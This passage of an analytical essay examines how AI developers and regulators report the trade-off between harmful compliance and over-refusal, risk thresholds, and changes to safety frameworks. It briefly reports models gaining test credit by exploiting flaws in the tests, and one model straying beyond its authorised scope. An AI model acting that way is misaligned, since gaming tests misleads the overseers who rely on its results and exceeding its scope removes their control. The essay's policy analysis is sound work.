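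OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), treats refusals differently. It lists them with contamination and broken test questions as things that can distort a capability score, and recommends reporting how many samples they affected. That count can help both evaluators who want to know what a model could do and customers with legitimate work, for whom refusals are part of the result.

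OpenAI's playbook distinguishes claims about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and how models compare under the same conditions. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible setup to test the first and the strongest credible attack to test the second. A developer that follows both recommendations will publish capability and safeguard scores from different settings. A trade-off is better reported as the third kind of claim, by testing one model under two sets of safeguards with the same tasks, tools and budget.

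OpenAI also recommends that reports show which of a model's successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. For example, the evaluation group METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about six hours. The same sensitivity check would work for borderline harmful answers.

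### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026.

The Code requires developers that sign it to decide what risk they will accept. For each systemic risk (a large-scale danger such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks), the developer must define measurable tiers based at least on the model's capabilities, or use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. It must then apply a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. It may release the model only if it judges each risk, and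 the overall risk, acceptable. The developer must therefore set its own threshold and justify it to the Commission's AI Office.

Developers can express their risk estimates in several ways, including a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and severity, or ranges of numbers. Only the last allows much comparison with a benefit. Suppose a developer put the chance of a serious incident at 1–5% and the damage at €1–10 billion. The expected loss would then lie between

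0.01 × €1 billion = €10 million and 0.05 × €10 billion = €500 million.

The range is very wide, but a critic could argue with each figure without first having to find out what it meant, as they would with "moderate".

Signatories must also give their reasons for releasing a model, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Stating these conditions resembles a sensitivity check on the decision. For each relevant evaluation, they must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, well beyond what the three reports from spring 2025 contained. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that evaluations under the Code must show internal validity (the result isn't an artefact of the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

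The company sends the full report to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The report must also include the system prompt and a list of topics on which the model should refuse requests, but the Code doesn't require the company to report how often the model refuses harmless requests on those topics.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires more public disclosure but less detail. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Every frontier developer must state a model's intended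 uses and any restrictions on them, but need not report how well the model works for those uses with its safeguards on.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not a tolerable probability, whereas aviation guidance gives both. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that rule would not cover a developer's use of selective figures to play down over-refusal.

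New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given courts a standard for acceptable risk, but not a numerical threshold. The version agreed with the governor instead follows California in requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers set the thresholds in both states.

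### Where the gap lies

The table compares the main documents on the points that matter for a trade-off. It leaves out AI 800-2 and the network's document, which focus on capability.

| Document | Both harmful compliance and over-refusal? | Tested setting? | Weights in a composite? | How results depend on the tester's choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISED Canada's post | No | Yes | Only through the formula for each measure | Only as general limitations |
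| STREAM | No | Yes, including safeguards | No | Yes, through other test conditions |
| Anthropic's wellbeing guidance | Yes | Yes, matched to the claim | No, but favours separate scores | Warns against scores that shift with small changes |
| OpenAI's playbook | No, counts refusals as a distortion | Yes, including safeguards | No | Yes, for disqualified successes |
| EU Code | No | Yes, for the AI Office | No | Yes, for the reasons for release |
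| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic's guidance asks for both error rates, and it is advice to grant applicants on one subject. None of the documents in the table recommends recalculating a ranking under different weights, even though developers and testing firms publish composite scores. These gaps may exist because most of the documents were written for other purposes. The EU and the two states want to know whether a model could cause a disaster, and STREAM is meant to let outsiders check the evidence. Over-refusal has little bearing on either purpose. It matters when a developer decides how strict to make its safeguards, and no one has written a reporting rule for that decision.

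The legal rules could push developers towards excessive caution, because a company that reports only catastrophic risk to regulators gets no regulatory credit for refusing fewer harmless questions. Customers can push the other way by leaving, but a student or a small security firm has little influence over a large developer. If regulators also required developers to report the over-refusal rate, they would at least see the burden that a safeguard places on such users.

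### The case against a rigid template

A rule requiring two error rates on a standard test would be easy to write, but developers could also easily train for the test. If a law published 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, a developer could train on them, or on thousands of close variations, and improve both rates without changing how its model responded to other prompts. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, as a warning about safety claims that companies control.

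ISED Canada warns that overly rigid reporting may encourage gaming or limit innovation. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft makes a similar point with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

These are good arguments against fixing the prompts or the passing score, but weaker ones against fixing what a developer must disclose. A company can't raise its score by stating its weights or naming the safeguards that were on, because those disclosures aren't scored. It could still choose easy harmless requests, so an outside tester should hold some prompts that the developer has never seen. ISED Canada recommends withholding a large part of any test set for this reason, and comparing results on the private and public parts to see whether a model has learned the public part.

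Publication can also help attackers. Readers can use a full account of a successful jailbreak to repeat it, and a biology test may contain questions and answers that are unsafe to post online. ISED Canada suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. The public version should still explain how the testers built and checked the data. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out a sensitive detail if it shows the detail to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in the report. SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets and security, but the company must generally describe and justify them and keep the full text for five years.

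Outside evaluators can check withheld material for readers only if they have access to it and may publish their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't share everything because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it has given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio has less access and needs approval to publish. Readers have less reason to rely on an evaluator's statement if the developer could have blocked a critical one, so a report should print the evaluator's access and publication terms next to the statement.

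Secrecy is a poor reason to omit the trade-off itself. The harmful compliance rate, the over-refusal rate, the number of prompts and the weights would barely help an attacker get past a filter. A breakdown of harmful compliance by topic for every combination of product, language and system prompt is riskier, because an attacker could look up the weakest combination. A developer could give that breakdown to a regulator or an outside evaluator and publish both rates for each main product.

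## Should developers state their own thresholds anyway?

Even when no outside limit applies, a developer has to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell, and that decision gives a rough idea of the developer's own limit. Anthropic sold Sonnet 4.6, in effect accepting a model that carried out 23.40% of the malicious requests in its Claude Code test. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra showed that the model strayed outside its authorised scope more than the company would accept, but OpenAI published no rate. However, a release shows only that the limit was no stricter than the result, and the developer may have relied on filters or benefits that the test left out.

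*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the nonprofit SaferAI, gives two reasons for companies to state how much risk they will accept. A company that doesn't state a level still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it. Stating a level also makes any later weakening visible. For example, xAI published a draft safety framework that contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, left out the thresholds.

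### What companies have stated so far

SaferAI's researchers assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% if it addressed the criterion partially and 100% if it met the highest standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments.

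Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting provisions that others already have.

Companies scored low on how well they define their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Ideally, the researchers say, a company would state both a severity and a probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of damage above $500 million. OpenAI put numbers on severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars) but didn't say what chance of it would be too high. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

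None of the companies set a measurable limit for its safeguards either, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% or a refusal rate above 99%. These ought to be among the easiest limits to state, since developers already measure such rates. But a minimum refusal rate would also need a limit on over-refusal.

The scores describe documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its document suggests. A company with lax thresholds could score well, because the researchers checked whether a threshold existed, not whether it was strict enough. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

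### Reasons for leaving the number out

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the gravest risks well enough to compare them with a numerical threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research skills, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A precise probability would make such a judgement look more reliable than it is. The objection is weaker for harmful compliance and over-refusal, which developers can count.

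Even with a rate that is easy to count, a developer may end up working towards the number. Suppose a model must refuse at least 95% of 500 harmful test prompts, and its true refusal rate is 94%. It will pass by luck about 20% of the time. If the developer makes small changes that leave the true rate alone and tests five versions, each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

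Once a version has passed, the rule gives the developer no reason to improve it.

A company may also choose a threshold that its new model already meets. If the model carries out 8% of malicious requests, the company can announce a limit of 10%. Readers can check for this by asking which recent models would have failed it. A 10% limit on the Claude Code test would at least have excluded Sonnet 4.6.

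### A survey of experts

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put many of these questions to experts. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and 166 people took part in September and October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), although fewer than 120 were still answering by the later questions. These are some of the average ratings:

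| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| There should be several types of threshold with different roles | 1.13 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
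| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The last statement had the lowest rating of all 98, so respondents gave little support to limits that a developer chooses alone, even as a stopgap. A developer could partly address this objection by asking outsiders to help choose the limit and verify the results.

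Respondents disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by the computing power used in training. They also disagreed about whether capability thresholds should decide when to pause development, and many were unsure how many tiers of threshold there should be. The average response was 0.00 on whether there should be a strict rule against releasing a model that exceeds a risk threshold. Private-sector respondents agreed less than others that weak evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (0.67 against 1.46) and that companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds such a threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

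Schuett and colleagues didn't ask survey respondents whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's main safety policy shows how competition can affect a self-imposed limit. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place.

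Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards. For models that could double the pace of AI progress, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that even users backed by powerful states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard if other developers don't.

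The company's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and Anthropic has not.

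Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This requirement resembles the final entry in the FDA's framework for drugs, and few AI documents contain anything like it. But the policy doesn't require a figure for the risk or set a level that benefits can't justify. It requires outside review only if a report covers highly capable models and omits information that a reader would need to judge its conclusions.

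In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits to high risk while defending the release will draw less scrutiny than breaking a public promise would have. They also point out that the promise was never absolute. From the policy's second version, a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. On balance they prefer an openly weaker policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

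Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more critical. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the best grade for its safety framework, a B−, but one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index urges Anthropic to reverse the change and adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk. It also criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause. Anthropic can't have started all of this weakening, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework already allowed for comparisons with competitors.

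The collective action problem is a reason not to promise a pause, but a much weaker reason not to say what level of risk would be unacceptable. Anthropic could name a level, report that a model exceeds it and explain why it is releasing the model anyway. Version 3.0 already commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and readers could check that acknowledgement against a stated level.

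### When the baseline moves

Anthropic's argument relies on marginal risk, which depends on the choice of baseline:

marginal risk = total risk with the model − baseline risk.

In version 3.0, the baseline includes the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway, so it rises whenever a competitor releases something more dangerous.

Suppose companies X and Y take turns to release models, and each considers a release acceptable if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of some disaster. With invented figures, five releases might look like this:

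| Release | Company | Chance before | Chance after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 2 | Y | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 3 | X | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 4 | Y | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | X | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |

Every release passes, but the chance of disaster has doubled. A 1.5% limit on total risk would have stopped the third release, and so would a rule allowing at most 0.5 points above the original 1.0%. The second rule also tests marginal risk, but it keeps the baseline fixed.

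X might reply that if it withheld the third model, Y would release an equivalent one and the chance would still reach 1.6%. If so, withholding the model achieves little. But Y can say the same about X, and both may then go ahead even though each would have stopped if it had been sure the other would too. A company that uses this argument should therefore give evidence of what its competitors are about to do. When the argument matters to a decision, version 3.0 requires Anthropic to compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

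Meta's threshold has a similar weakness. It applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so it may stop applying once a competitor's model can do the same.

Usefulness can erode in the same way. If the share of harmless requests refused rises by one percentage point with each release, a developer can call every change slight even as the rate goes from 2% to 7% over five releases. Comparing each new model with a fixed older model, as well as with the previous version, would reveal both kinds of drift.

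### Provisional limits, ranges and rules set before testing

A developer that doubts its numbers can publish a provisional limit, with its reasons and a date for reviewing it. Anthropic's first policy shows why a review is useful. It called for tests every three months, but in October 2024 the company changed this to six because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. Readers could recognise these as lapses because Anthropic had published its rules.

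A company could revise a limit just as a model is about to fail it. Setting a review date in advance makes this harder, particularly if models already in testing remain under the old limit. The developer could also show how its last few models would have fared under both limits. Frequent revision weakens the protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fourth revision in less than five months. Version 3.3 had already changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic does keep a public log of the changes, whereas SaferAI's researchers found that other companies had rewritten their frameworks without one.

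A range suits cases where people agree on the extremes. Schuett and colleagues found support for ALARP's three zones, in which a company has to justify not reducing a risk in the middle zone. For malicious coding requests, a developer might rule out release above 10% compliance and require no further justification below 2%. Sonnet 5, at 7.63%, would fall in between, so Anthropic would have to say which stricter settings it had tried and how many permitted tasks each would have lost. The range must be fairly narrow, since one from 1% to 50% would leave nearly everything to the developer's discretion.

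Publishing a decision rule before testing goes further, because the developer states what it will do with the results. For settings A to E, the rule could be to release whichever setting completes the most harmless tasks while refusing at least 95% of harmful requests. This rule selects B. Lowering the minimum to 92% selects E, and lowering it to 90% selects C.

The rule also has to specify how to handle sampling error. B refused 96% of harmful requests, but with 500 prompts the 95% interval runs from about 94.3% to 97.7%. If the whole interval must lie above 95%, only A passes, and the share of tasks completed for users falls by 14 percentage points. A developer that left this open could wait for the results and then choose whichever reading favoured the setting it wanted to sell. The developer should also state how many versions it may test, because if it keeps testing new ones, one will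 eventually pass by chance.

Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or prove too strict, and because its best tests changed often. A developer can allow for these problems by setting the rule and a minimum set of tests in advance, then adding other tests as needed. If the added tests change the decision, the developer should also publish the original result and explain why it departed from the rule.

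The experts in the survey were evenly balanced on strict rules against release, but they strongly agreed, with a score of 1.49, that a company should scrutinise a model further if it exceeds a risk threshold. A rule that requires more scrutiny and a public explanation after a failed test fits those answers better than an automatic ban. Companies could also keep following such a rule under competition, because a company that felt forced to release a model could still do so, and its customers would know by how much the model had missed the company's own limit.
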